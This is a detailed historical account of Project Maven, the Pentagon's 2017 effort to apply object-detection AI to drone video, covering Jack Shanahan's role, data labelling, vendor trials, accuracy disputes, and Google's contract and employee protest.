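# Jack Shanahan and Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program

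## The drone video backlog and the founding of the team, to May 2017

Project Maven is the everyday name of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, a small office that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created on 26 April 2017 to move artificial intelligence from the laboratory into American military use. Its first task was to run object-recognition software on drone video from the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), and the first algorithms reached users that December. Lt. Gen. John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan of the Air Force directed the team until the end of 2018.

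Early in his career, Shanahan flew in the back seat of F-4 and F-15E fighters, operating the sensors and weapons. He later moved into intelligence. The U.S. Air Force's official biography, *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*, lists his command of an intelligence group and then of the service's whole intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance agency. In August 2015 he became Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support), a post under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence that later put him in charge of Maven.

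### Too much video

Full-motion video is continuous video filmed from a drone or aircraft. Raw footage is of little use to a commander until someone has cleaned it up, watched it, worked out what it shows and sent the result to the people who need it. The military calls this chain processing, exploitation and dissemination. Shanahan thought the Pentagon could cope with the processing and dissemination, but that exploitation was the problem. In a talk to an industry group in early 2017, which Defense News reported, he gave the example of an analyst who watches a screen for 12 hours a day to see whether a white pickup truck has entered or left a compound.

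The Air Force received 4,806 hours of drone video in 2001 and 327,384 hours in 2011, according to The Verge's *US Air Force and ESPN team up to analyze drone footage* (2012). One person would need about 37 years without sleep to watch the 2011 total. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Richard Shultz of Tufts University and Gen. Richard Clarke, then head of Special Operations Command, cite an estimate that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, collected some 700,000 hours, or eighty years, of video in 2017. That estimate is not directly comparable with the Air Force totals, which count the video received by one service.

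In 2012 the standard remedy for the backlog was to add analysts. That summer, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* reported on a RAND study that urged the Air Force to do so. Five years later, Shanahan told an intelligence-industry conference that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

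He also thought the existing analysts were badly used. They spent 80 percent of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks associated with staring at full-motion video," he said in a May 2017 interview, printed in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*. An analyst who saw something typically typed it into a spreadsheet by hand. About 60 percent of the footage held nothing of interest, because the aircraft was flying to or from the place it was meant to film. The 80 percent figure was his estimate, and he cited no study for it. He gave roughly the same proportion in 2025, when he spoke of shifts of 10 to 12 hours in which perhaps two hours mattered.

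Some footage had no analyst at all. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from a small tactical drone in Baghdad and asked who was analyzing it. Nobody was, and by Shanahan's account Kendall was not too happy about that. Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of what one drone's sensors produced, and that people never looked at most of the rest.

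### How a vision model learns

Maven adopted object detection, a form of computer vision. A detection model draws a box around each object it finds in an image and assigns the box a class ("vehicle", "person") and a confidence score. It learns from thousands of images in which people have marked and named the objects, rather than from written rules for what a truck looks like. During training, the model produces its own boxes and classes for an image, and a program measures how far they are from the human labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After very many repetitions, the model can handle new images, provided they look enough like the training images. Allen stresses that performance suffers in the field unless the training images cover different altitudes, viewing angles, resolutions and densities of objects.

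Much the same principle applies to video, which is a series of still frames. Labelling is the expensive part, and it is the same kind of dull work that the software is supposed to eliminate.

Image recognition in 2017 was good but erratic. Breaking Defense's report on Maven's founding described a favorite slide of Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It showed a baby clutching a toothbrush, which a program had captioned as a young boy with a baseball bat. Prabhakar used it to show that such systems make mistakes no human would. The equivalent error in drone video is a false detection, in which the software draws a box to mark an object that isn't there.

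### From a working group to a demonstration

Complaints from the field and from Central Command's headquarters led to the creation of an Automation Working Group in the Under Secretary's intelligence office in October 2016. According to Shultz and Clarke, its task was to study every option for automating video exploitation. The group spent two months on the study and visited leading AI companies, where engineers were applying computer vision to products such as self-driving cars. It concluded that the solution was in Silicon Valley rather than in the defense laboratories or the traditional contractors. Its presentation opened with a slide of the AI billboards along Highway 101, the road from San Francisco to the Valley.

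Shanahan has explained the turn to industry in much the same way. His office asked around the department and found excellent research but nothing ready for near-term use. Then groups outside his office, including the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost and In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture fund, pointed out how much video YouTube receives every day. By that standard, the military's problem was not overwhelming. Shanahan gave this account to a Stanford class in 2020, and the course's teacher, Blank, paraphrased it in *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4*.

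Work was interested and wanted to see a demonstration. A colleague of Marine Col. Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer in the same Pentagon office, went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen each time a particular object appeared. These details come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, as summarized in Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Shultz and Clarke describe what seems to be the same demonstration, in which the software marked vehicles with dots and stored them for later use. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that one presentation also used a well-known clip of commercial software labelling everything in sight during a James Bond motorcycle chase.

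It was a modest piece of engineering, but it persuaded Work. He asked for a formal proposal, which he titled *Modernizing PED for 21st Century Warfare: Go Big with Automation*. PED stands for processing, exploitation and dissemination. The working group had the proposal ready by mid-February 2017, and Work approved the project ten weeks later.

### The memo of 26 April 2017

Work opened his short founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), by writing that the department had taken "tentative steps" in AI, but that he remained convinced that "we need to do much more, and move much faster." The team's general objective was to turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence quickly.

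The first, much smaller task was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of video from tactical drones and medium-altitude aircraft, to support the campaign against ISIS. Work divided this task into three parts.

1. Organize a data-labelling effort, and develop, buy or modify the algorithms.
2. Identify the computing power needed and a way to get it into the field.
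3. Integrate the algorithms with "Programs of Record" in 90-day sprints. A program of record is an established military program with its own place in the budget, so Maven was to add its software to systems that the forces already had.

In commercial software development, a sprint is a short fixed period that ends with something users can try. Government Executive described the plan as three phases of 90 days each, one for each line of work. As worded, however, the memo applies the sprints only to integration. Shanahan was also already saying in public that he wanted capabilities in users' hands within 2017, and three consecutive phases starting in late April would have run into January 2018. That deadline does not appear in the memo; Kraus, following Manson, attributes it to Work.

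The early sprints were to supply object detection, classification and alerts, and later ones were to supply more advanced computer vision. If the sprints succeeded, the team would move on to other areas of defense intelligence. Work also told the team to consolidate existing AI initiatives across the defense intelligence agencies and offices. This was a large mandate for a team that, by Allen's count, started with six members, none of them expert in AI or even computer science.

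On control, Work gave oversight to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and made the Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support) the team's director. He named the post, not Shanahan. A steering group of senior officials from the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the services and the Pentagon's General Counsel would add a further layer of oversight, and a project office and a working group of colonel-level officers would give support. The line that probably mattered most comes near the end: the team would report directly to Work, with monthly updates. The first was due on 1 May, five days after he signed, and two of those days were a weekend. (Shultz and Clarke date the team's establishment to 20 May. The memo carries a stamp of 26 April.)

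In a November 2017 interview, published as OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan recalled Work's reasoning for giving the job to an intelligence office. Work told him that AI was a matter for the whole department, "but nobody else is doing it fast and at scale, so you're it."

Work's order came with no money. The team was too new to have its own line in the budget, and in May it was waiting for Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million. Congress appropriates money for stated purposes, so the Pentagon has to ask before spending it on something else, a process it calls reprogramming. Such a request counts as a "new start" when it creates a program that earlier legislation did not authorize, according to Sludge's *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (2018). (Sludge's example is a different $70 million request, made a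 year later for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.) Shanahan was impatient, saying in May that given the return on the investment, "we should have paid these bills a long time ago." Funding began in June, according to a commentary posted that December by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Allen counts Maven's six-month delivery target from when the money arrived, not from the date of the memo.

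### Who did what

Allen wrote in 2017 that Shanahan directed Maven and Cukor led it. Shanahan gave the speeches and interviews and reported to Work. Cukor, whose title was chief, ran the daily work. He had once tracked al-Qaeda suspects in Afghanistan with Excel tables and PowerPoint diagrams, and found the tools nearly useless. Shanahan has never claimed Cukor's role as his own. In Blank's paraphrase, he called himself "top cover for the disrupter", meaning that he protected a subordinate who upset people. In the podcast *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (Atkinson and Whisman, 2021), Shanahan said that Cukor, a Marine colonel, had done things he doubted anyone else could have done.

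Shanahan said in the OTH interview that the Strategic Capabilities Office had a Project Maven, which covered AI for overhead imagery, before his team was founded. The office, a Pentagon unit under Will Roper, finds new uses for existing weapons and technology. Shanahan's people joined forces with Roper's and kept the name. The earlier project was probably the one Government Executive described as a year-old effort to find mobile missile launchers, largely in satellite images.

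Accounts differ on where the idea came from. In Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters Here* (2025), Shanahan said that sensors had become a "catastrophic success", collecting more than people could process, so he sent a small team to look for answers. The team found them in the commercial market, and a demonstration persuaded Work. Manson credits Cukor with conceiving the project, and says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of the underlying vision was his before Maven began. She also starts her account with Work, who feared that China was learning to get around American firepower and saw AI as a step toward autonomous systems. She told The Wire China that Cukor attended the "Breakfast Club", a group of defense and intelligence officials who were looking for ways to keep the American lead. In her account, interest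 in AI came first, and drone video then became the pilot project.

Shanahan's and Manson's accounts of who came up with the idea conflict less than they seem to. Shanahan said in 2021 that he "gave that problem" to the colonel, which leaves credit for the solution to Cukor. Manson spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year, so her account reflects his perspective, while Shanahan's reflects that of the officer responsible for the backlog. Both motives are documented before the memo, one in Kendall's visit to Baghdad and the other in Work's long campaign for military AI. Shanahan's office probably would not have arrived at computer vision without Cukor, though the evidence doesn't settle it.

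### Why a narrow problem

Shanahan said in May 2017 that everyone had warned him against taking on too much at first. "You have to go after a manageable problem, solve it, show early wins," he said, and only then "open Pandora's box" and take on the rest of the department's problems. According to Allen, experts in industry and universities told the Pentagon to find a narrowly defined problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster.

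Drone video easily met the demand for data, but it met the condition about lives only while the software did clerical work. As Allen concedes, the stakes are low when AI counts cars, but the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked.

According to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. She told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions, partly because targeting belonged to operations and Maven was an intelligence project that its founders did not want to see fail before it started. The memo does not contain the word either, but Shanahan used it in public within weeks of the founding. Asked in May 2017 what companies might eventually contribute,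 he listed "intelligence", "targeting", "collection management" and "sensor fusion".

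## Building and fielding the first algorithms, May to December 2017

In the summer of 2017 Col. Cukor said that Maven's immediate focus was 38 classes of object that the department needed to spot in the fight against ISIS. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that he described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger "software-hardware container". Commercial computer vision was already very good, so the code was not the bottleneck. The Pentagon lacked labelled video of its own, computers that could train a model on it, and a way to show analysts the results.

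### Collecting and labelling the video

The military had years of drone video but could use very little of it. Manson told The Wire China that the first footage the team was offered was old, had been kept in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team had to persuade one organization after another to let it collect new material, including video from helicopters. Recordings were also stored separately at different classification levels, and a system with access to one store could not reach the others.

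So the team used the mail. In their Modern War Institute essay, Shultz and Clarke describe the route the video took.

1. Data engineers bought hard drives that held several terabytes each and mailed them to units in the field. The units copied their richest video onto the drives and sent them to Special Operations Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida.
2. Handlers in Tampa moved the video to a storage platform, where reviewers picked out what was suitable for training.
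3. Handlers moved that selection to a second platform, where labellers cleaned and catalogued it.
4. Handlers copied the labelled data back onto portable drives, which went to a laboratory for algorithm development.

Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time, and every step needed a person.

Labelling went badly at first. The team tried volunteers from the armed services, whose work was poor and inconsistent, according to Manson. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Inconsistent labels harm training. If one person labels a pickup as a truck and another labels it as a car, the training program will count some of the model's answers on pickups as wrong, whatever the model learns. The team then went through a series of companies, with varying success. Shanahan told OTH in November that the labelling firm then under contract had provided software and training.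 Cukor had said earlier that the firm's services would allow "our workforce" to label the data, so government employees probably did much of the work.

Allen wrote on 21 December that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January. Getting there from 150,000 would have taken about 20,000 new images a day for six weeks, so either people had already labelled far more than that when he wrote, or the goal was very optimistic.

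Training also needed graphics processors, chips that do many small calculations at once. The department had spent years and billions of dollars moving its work to the cloud, but Allen says it had built none of that infrastructure with AI in mind. Maven had to build its own computing clusters. According to Defense One's *DOD Maven AI project develops first algorithms, starts testing* (2017), the project had its own cloud by November, but its certification was still pending.

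### Four start-ups and the same data

Cukor promised a competition among vendors that summer, saying, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." By mid-November four start-ups were under contract, two of them from Silicon Valley. In what Shanahan called "the Darwinism approach", each start-up built its own algorithm from the same labelled data.

Giving every vendor the same data made the comparison fair, because differences in the results would come from their methods. It also meant that the year-end delivery did not depend on one company. Shanahan expected some of the four algorithms to suit full-motion video and planned to keep the others in reserve for later problems, but he gave no scores. He also said that a much larger company, one of the best-known internet firms, was working on video from Gorgon Stare, a harder task. Gorgon Stare is a set of cameras on a Reaper drone that can film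 a whole town at once.

Maven labelled data, built computers, trained algorithms and collected users' opinions at the same time. In a traditional defense purchase, as Allen describes it, one organization defines what a product must do and others develop, produce and deploy it, each finishing its work before handing over to the next. The Maven team gave early versions to people who knew drone video from the war against ISIS, who could quickly tell the developers when they were on the wrong track. The four algorithms were ready for testing in November, when the whole team still numbered about a dozen.

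### From a box to a place on the map

Maven's software drew a box around each object it found in the video, named the object and tracked it, but the box did not show where the object was on the ground. The team therefore paired its algorithms with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps application for georegistration, which means working out the map coordinates of an object seen in the video. The calculation generally depends on the aircraft's position, the camera's angle and the height of the ground. Minotaur then showed the object's location on a map. Analysts had been doing all this by hand, Shanahan said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*.

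There he presented the pairing as a way to improve situational awareness. A few weeks earlier, in the OTH interview, he had said that georegistration "will allow for targeting and other operational activities".

Shultz and Clarke are less positive about how well it worked. By their account, the software could display objects on a map, but analysts could not at first attach a location to an object, which they had hoped to do so that they could watch and follow it. The plan in the founding memo was to add software to systems the forces already had, but putting the algorithms into these older systems caused many technical problems. The team had initially thought it only had to find the best algorithms, and it learned at remote bases that it also needed a new interface.

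The algorithms ran on the computers that received the video. In November Shanahan had talked about loading them onto the drones, but the December report describes that as a later goal.

### Sprints and "prototype warfare"

Shanahan planned three sprints. The first would cover fairly few object classes and platforms, with limited performance requirements, and all of these would grow considerably by the third. The reports of the first trial mention people, vehicles and buildings, so the software that reached users in December probably covered far fewer than Cukor's 38 classes.

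He called the attitude behind this "prototype warfare," a willingness to deliver software quickly, knowing it was imperfect. He saw little point in waiting for a flawless algorithm, because it would probably be obsolete, or at least less useful, after six months. He also favored early delivery because nobody could predict how analysts would use the software until they had it. Analysts therefore sat with the software engineers from the beginning, so that the engineers could learn how people would use the tools on operations while the analysts learned what the tools could do.

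Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, an officer on the project, described the same idea from the user's perspective in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018). The interface had a button marked "Train AI" that started retraining the algorithm. Floyd compared the software to a young airman on the first day of work, who needs some time to understand the mission. He said that if an airman in the field had "an 80 percent capability, and a good user guide," both the airman and the software could improve.

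The approach makes sense when mistakes do little harm and users have time to correct them. It also moves part of the testing from the laboratory to people on operations, who already have other work. Shultz and Clarke say that early attempts to retrain the algorithms at remote bases had many shortcomings.

Shanahan expected a different kind of rough start, in which analysts would be slow to trust software that worked. He predicted that for the first couple of months the algorithms would identify objects "perfectly well" while analysts kept staring at the screen out of habit. He compared them to pilots who at first preferred their dials to a head-up display.

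### The December trial

The first trial took place in early December on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone, with intelligence analysts from Special Operations Command. Government Executive reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent after just over a week. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, which Shanahan called "maybe one of our most impressive achievements".

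The algorithms needed the updates because the trial site did not look like the training footage, which was thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. Shanahan said the site might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in certain videos. A detection model works only on images that resemble its training set, so a change of background can make it miss trucks or draw boxes around bushes or animals. Retraining on local video adds the missing examples to the training set.

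Later experience supports this. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent, partly because of snow, until vendors retrained the models on new images. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives a figure of less than 30 percent, and at times less than 10, for the first generation of models in new terrain. That figure is third-hand, from an Intercept article that cites Manson's book.

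The location of the trial is uncertain. Government Executive put it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. But Shanahan had told OTH on 16 November that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa within three weeks, and Floyd said the following May that Maven had been in use there since December. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that draws on Manson's reporting, says Maven was introduced in both theaters in December 2017, in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle airbase in Somalia.

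The trial Shanahan described seems more likely to have taken place in Africa. Floyd recalled about six updates in five days at the African deployment, which sounds like the same episode as Shanahan's six in eight days. A mismatch between the local scenery and training video from the Middle East would also be odd if the trial took place in the Middle East, though the region is varied enough that this isn't decisive. However, Shabibi writes that the models were first trained on footage from Somalia, and if so, the mismatch there should have been small.

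### The software in the closet

Allen's article and Manson's book give conflicting accounts of what users thought of the technology. In December 2017, Allen wrote that it was "getting strong praise" from military intelligence users, and he called it a game-changing capability. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's book, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it.

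Shultz and Clarke's account falls between the two. Teams from a naval special warfare group were the first to get the tools and were not immediately impressed, but said they could see the potential. The algorithms produced many false detections, were only around 50 percent accurate, and had trouble telling men, women and children apart. This account deserves a good deal of weight because Clarke was the head of Special Operations Command, Maven's main partner, and had no obvious reason to make the project look bad, and because the essay is otherwise enthusiastic about it.

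The teams instead asked for alerts about activity next to the area an analyst was watching, a way to follow an object once the software had found it, and a dot they could click to create a target.

Allen may have heard from other people, such as the analysts who had worked with the developers on early versions, and he was writing within weeks of the first delivery. Maven could fail in Somalia with fewer repercussions. According to Shabibi, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

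The operators later returned to the software and, with help from a Maven contractor, found it sometimes useful for detecting people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Shanahan's forecast about the head-up display was wrong, at least in Somalia. He had expected the software to work and the users to be stubborn, but the users there had a fairly good reason to switch it off.

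### Two ways to count a correct detection

Software can be right 80 percent of the time even if more than half its detections are wrong, because the two figures may measure different things.

In an invented example, a drone films an area with 50 vehicles. The software draws 100 boxes marked "vehicle". Of these, 45 are each on a different vehicle, and the other 55 are on rocks, sheds and shadows. The software misses 5 vehicles.

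Precision is the share of the boxes that are right:

Precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes drawn = 45 ÷ 100 = 45 percent

Recall is the share of the real objects that the software found:

Recall = objects found ÷ objects present = 45 ÷ 50 = 90 percent

In the same hour of video, the system could find nine out of ten vehicles even though most of the boxes it drew were wrong. An official citing the detection rate and an operator who had to check each box could therefore give truthful but very different accounts of how well it worked.

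Users can trade one measure for the other by changing the confidence score below which the software hides boxes. If a higher limit in the invented example leaves 50 boxes, 35 of them right, precision rises to 70 percent, but recall falls to 70 percent because the software now misses 15 vehicles. The better setting depends on the job. An analyst searching hours of video of empty desert may accept false boxes to avoid missing anything, while a team in the middle of an operation may find them intolerable.

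None of the sources state which measure they used. Government Executive's wording, that the computer identified objects correctly about 80 percent of the time, could mean recall or the share of boxes labeled correctly. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the figure as an "accuracy rate", which is no clearer. The 50 percent in Shultz and Clarke seems more like precision, and Kraus's "more than half" refers to precision.

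The difference in measures may therefore explain much of the gap between 80 percent and the other figures, but probably not all of it. The figures also come from different sites and dates, and an average over a week of daily retraining is weak evidence of how the software performed after the engineers left. Manson says the team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for how accurate human analysts were.

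### How fast, and what "fielded" meant

Maven is most often praised for its speed, and the dates support this. It fielded its first algorithms in early December, just over seven months after the founding memo and about six months after the funding arrived in June. Counting from the October 2016 working group, it took about fourteen months, which is still very quick for a Pentagon program. Allen notes that most take years or even decades to reach the battlefield.

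By December, the software was running on live video from real missions, and Shanahan said the team was learning to put AI into systems that people used "day in and day out", not into "test beds". But it was a first version for one type of small drone, and engineers were updating it almost daily. The team planned to send it "back to war" in January with further changes to the software and hardware. This is close to what most people would call a test, so "fielded" is a loose description. Shanahan's own term, prototype warfare, fits better than the "finished product" he had promised for December in the OTH interview.

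The delivery also covered only part of the memo's first task, which included video from medium-altitude aircraft as well as tactical drones. The team expected to extend the work to the larger Predators and Reapers by summer 2018.

Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before, a more demanding goal than meeting a delivery date. The accounts of the December trial include no measurement of analysts' output. Shanahan, who thought the department had never shown that such tools reduce the number of people needed, said only that Maven had started to give analysts "a little bit of time back".

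## Company partners, Google's exit and wider use, 2018

Shanahan went to commercial firms mainly because they employed the engineers he needed. In May 2017 he told Defense One, in an interview that Government Executive carried, that there was "only so much" high-end AI talent in the world and most of it was in Silicon Valley, where he was scouting at the time. He considered industry "light years ahead" of the Pentagon. Cukor gave a more practical reason that summer, in remarks that the Department of Defense published. He said there was no "black box" that the government could simply buy, so his team had to put the pieces together with commercial partners. Special authority to buy quickly gave him about 36 months to work out which parts of the job belonged to government and how best to involve industry.

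### Finding the companies

*Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) reports that the team reached many of its outside experts through two Pentagon bodies. One was the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's Silicon Valley outpost. Its former head of machine learning said on the podcast Eye on AI that he had helped manage Google's part of Maven.

The other was the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and until early 2018 he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The board's minutes describe an "advisory role" on Maven for its members. Schmidt led a board that advised the project when Google joined it, but Conger and Cameron do not report that he had any part in choosing Google.

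Shanahan also spoke at an industry day in Silver Spring, Maryland, on 24 October 2017. Pellerin reports in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* that more than 100 companies attended and over 300 people heard him. The event came too late to help much with the December delivery, since Google had signed in September and the four start-ups had algorithms ready for testing by November. It probably served mainly to find partners for the second phase, in which Maven was to take on other kinds of intelligence data.

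### What each partner did

The labelling firm worked on both unclassified and classified networks, while the start-ups competed to build detection algorithms for ordinary drone video. Google worked on the harder problem of wide-area video, which shows too much ground for an analyst to watch all of it. Shanahan called it "more of a PhD-level challenge" in the OTH interview and said his team badly needed the company's software engineers. He did not name the company but almost certainly meant Google, whose employees later described its Maven work as a system for wide-area imagery.

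Kraus lists Microsoft among Maven's early partners but doesn't describe its task. Kraus also writes that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place after it left. Amazon's cloud division already had some Maven computing work in 2017, according to a Google email.

Cukor brought in Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped introduce to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Maven's first users saw its detections in the programs they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor asked a few organizations, including Palantir and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, to develop a dedicated platform that would show the detections alongside video and other data. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. The company's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson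 that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

### The inspector general's evaluation

The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers five awards that the Pentagon made between September 2018 and February 2020. Four were contracts, three with ECS Federal and one with MORSE Corporation, and the fifth was a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners.

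The inspector general found that officials had monitored all five properly. Maven's chief, which was Cukor's post, served as technical monitor on every one. He and an official from the Army Research Laboratory met the contractors weekly to discuss progress and problems, and he reviewed their finances every week. But the team had never written down its measures and procedures, so the knowledge could be lost when people left or another agency took over. The inspector general recommended that Maven document its methods and that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider them for wider use. Maven supplied the documents in October 2021, and the acquisition office agreed to a review.

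The evaluation is decent evidence that Maven closely monitored its contractors. It is weaker evidence of the quality of their work, because the evaluators interviewed only officials from Maven, the Army's contracting office and the Army laboratory, not users. It also leaves out the 2017 awards, including the one that caused the controversy.

### The Google contract

Google signed an 18-month subcontract with ECS Federal in September 2017. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defense sales team, who told colleagues the whole deal was worth $25–30 million, including $15 million for Google. She expected budgeted spending to reach "250 M per year" as the program grew.

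The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected annual revenue. Black's wording could also refer to the whole program's budget, which is at least as plausible because Google was getting only about half of the first deal. Google saw Maven as a route to larger business. Black linked the program to the Pentagon's plans for a huge cloud contract and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

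Both sides kept the arrangement quiet. According to Black, the terms barred press releases without mutual consent, and the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, feared that the story would be "red meat to the media". Black warned that Google's role would "eventually get out" and asked whether it would be better to announce it on the company's own terms, but the company did not announce it.

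Shanahan visited in October and met 50 members of Google's Maven team. According to the company's internal timeline, he told them that the Pentagon should never again field anything "without a built-in AI capability". The following week, a Google team went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who were due to start testing its software in June 2018.

### The protest

News of the contract spread on an internal Google mailing list in early 2018, and Conger and Cameron made it public in March. Google told them it was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The company said the technology flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". A Pentagon spokesperson refused to name any Maven contractor.

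Google's description was accurate but understated the work, which involved much more than letting a customer download free software. The internal timeline shows that Google engineers repeatedly worked with the military to improve the product, including its user interface, and considered "more challenging use-cases".

About a week after the disclosure, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to Google's leaders that it was concerned Maven could contribute to fully autonomous weapons. Google employees made a different argument in a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which sUAS News' *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (2018) reprints in full. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military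 had it, the technology "could easily be used to assist in these tasks".

They also thought Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire, and they rejected the defense that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. They wanted Pichai to cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

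More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter when The New York Times reported on it in early April. At a staff meeting that month, Greene said that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more Maven work until it had them, and she apologized for signing the contract without them, according to Fortune (2018). She also told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but the leaked emails cast doubt on that figure at the end of May. By early June, more than 4,600 people had signed the letter and at least 13 had resigned, according to Firstpost.

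On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018).

### The AI principles of June 2018

Six days later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any other technology built or used mainly to hurt people or to help someone do so directly. It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

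The wording of these principles probably would not have ruled out Maven. Google maintained that its Maven work was meant to help analysts and save lives, and object detection has many uses that injure nobody. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) defended the contract on those grounds and confirmed that Google would not seek another. She also conceded that the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology", which was close to the employees' argument.

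Google's later conduct fits this narrow reading. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told employees by email that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. In the email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, he also wrote that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

### Wider use in 2018

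Maven kept growing during the protest. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon gave the project another $100 million, according to The Intercept. Kraus, summarizing Manson's book, says Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. By then its algorithms were analyzing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and surveillance balloons as well as drone video. Many potential users were still reluctant, so the number of sites is a better measure of how widely the team had distributed the software than of how much analysts relied on it.

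Google's algorithms were part of this expansion and supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Maven lost its Google engineers that year because of the protest, but the team kept using the algorithms while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, including the maintenance of the algorithms.

Shanahan left around the end of 2018 to direct the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's new central AI office. Cukor stayed and ran Maven until late 2021.

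### Shanahan and Walker on the same stage

In November 2019 Shanahan and Walker appeared together at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Schmidt sat beside them. Breaking Defense (2019) called the session an "unlikely lovefest".

Shanahan blamed Google's exit on secrecy. FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary ...’* reports that he said transparency, and a willingness to talk about what each side wanted, might be the biggest lesson he took from it. Because neither Google nor the Pentagon had explained the project, "wild stories and assumptions" took over, until people could hardly mention Maven without calling it controversial. He said it was not controversial to him or his team.

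He called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", an early warning of trouble that would have reached some other project sooner or later. He was glad it had come in peacetime, not on the verge of a conflict when the Pentagon was asking for help. He said Google had given Maven "tremendous support", from its senior leaders to its engineers, and had delivered products that pleased his team. Some of those engineers had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues who objected to the project.

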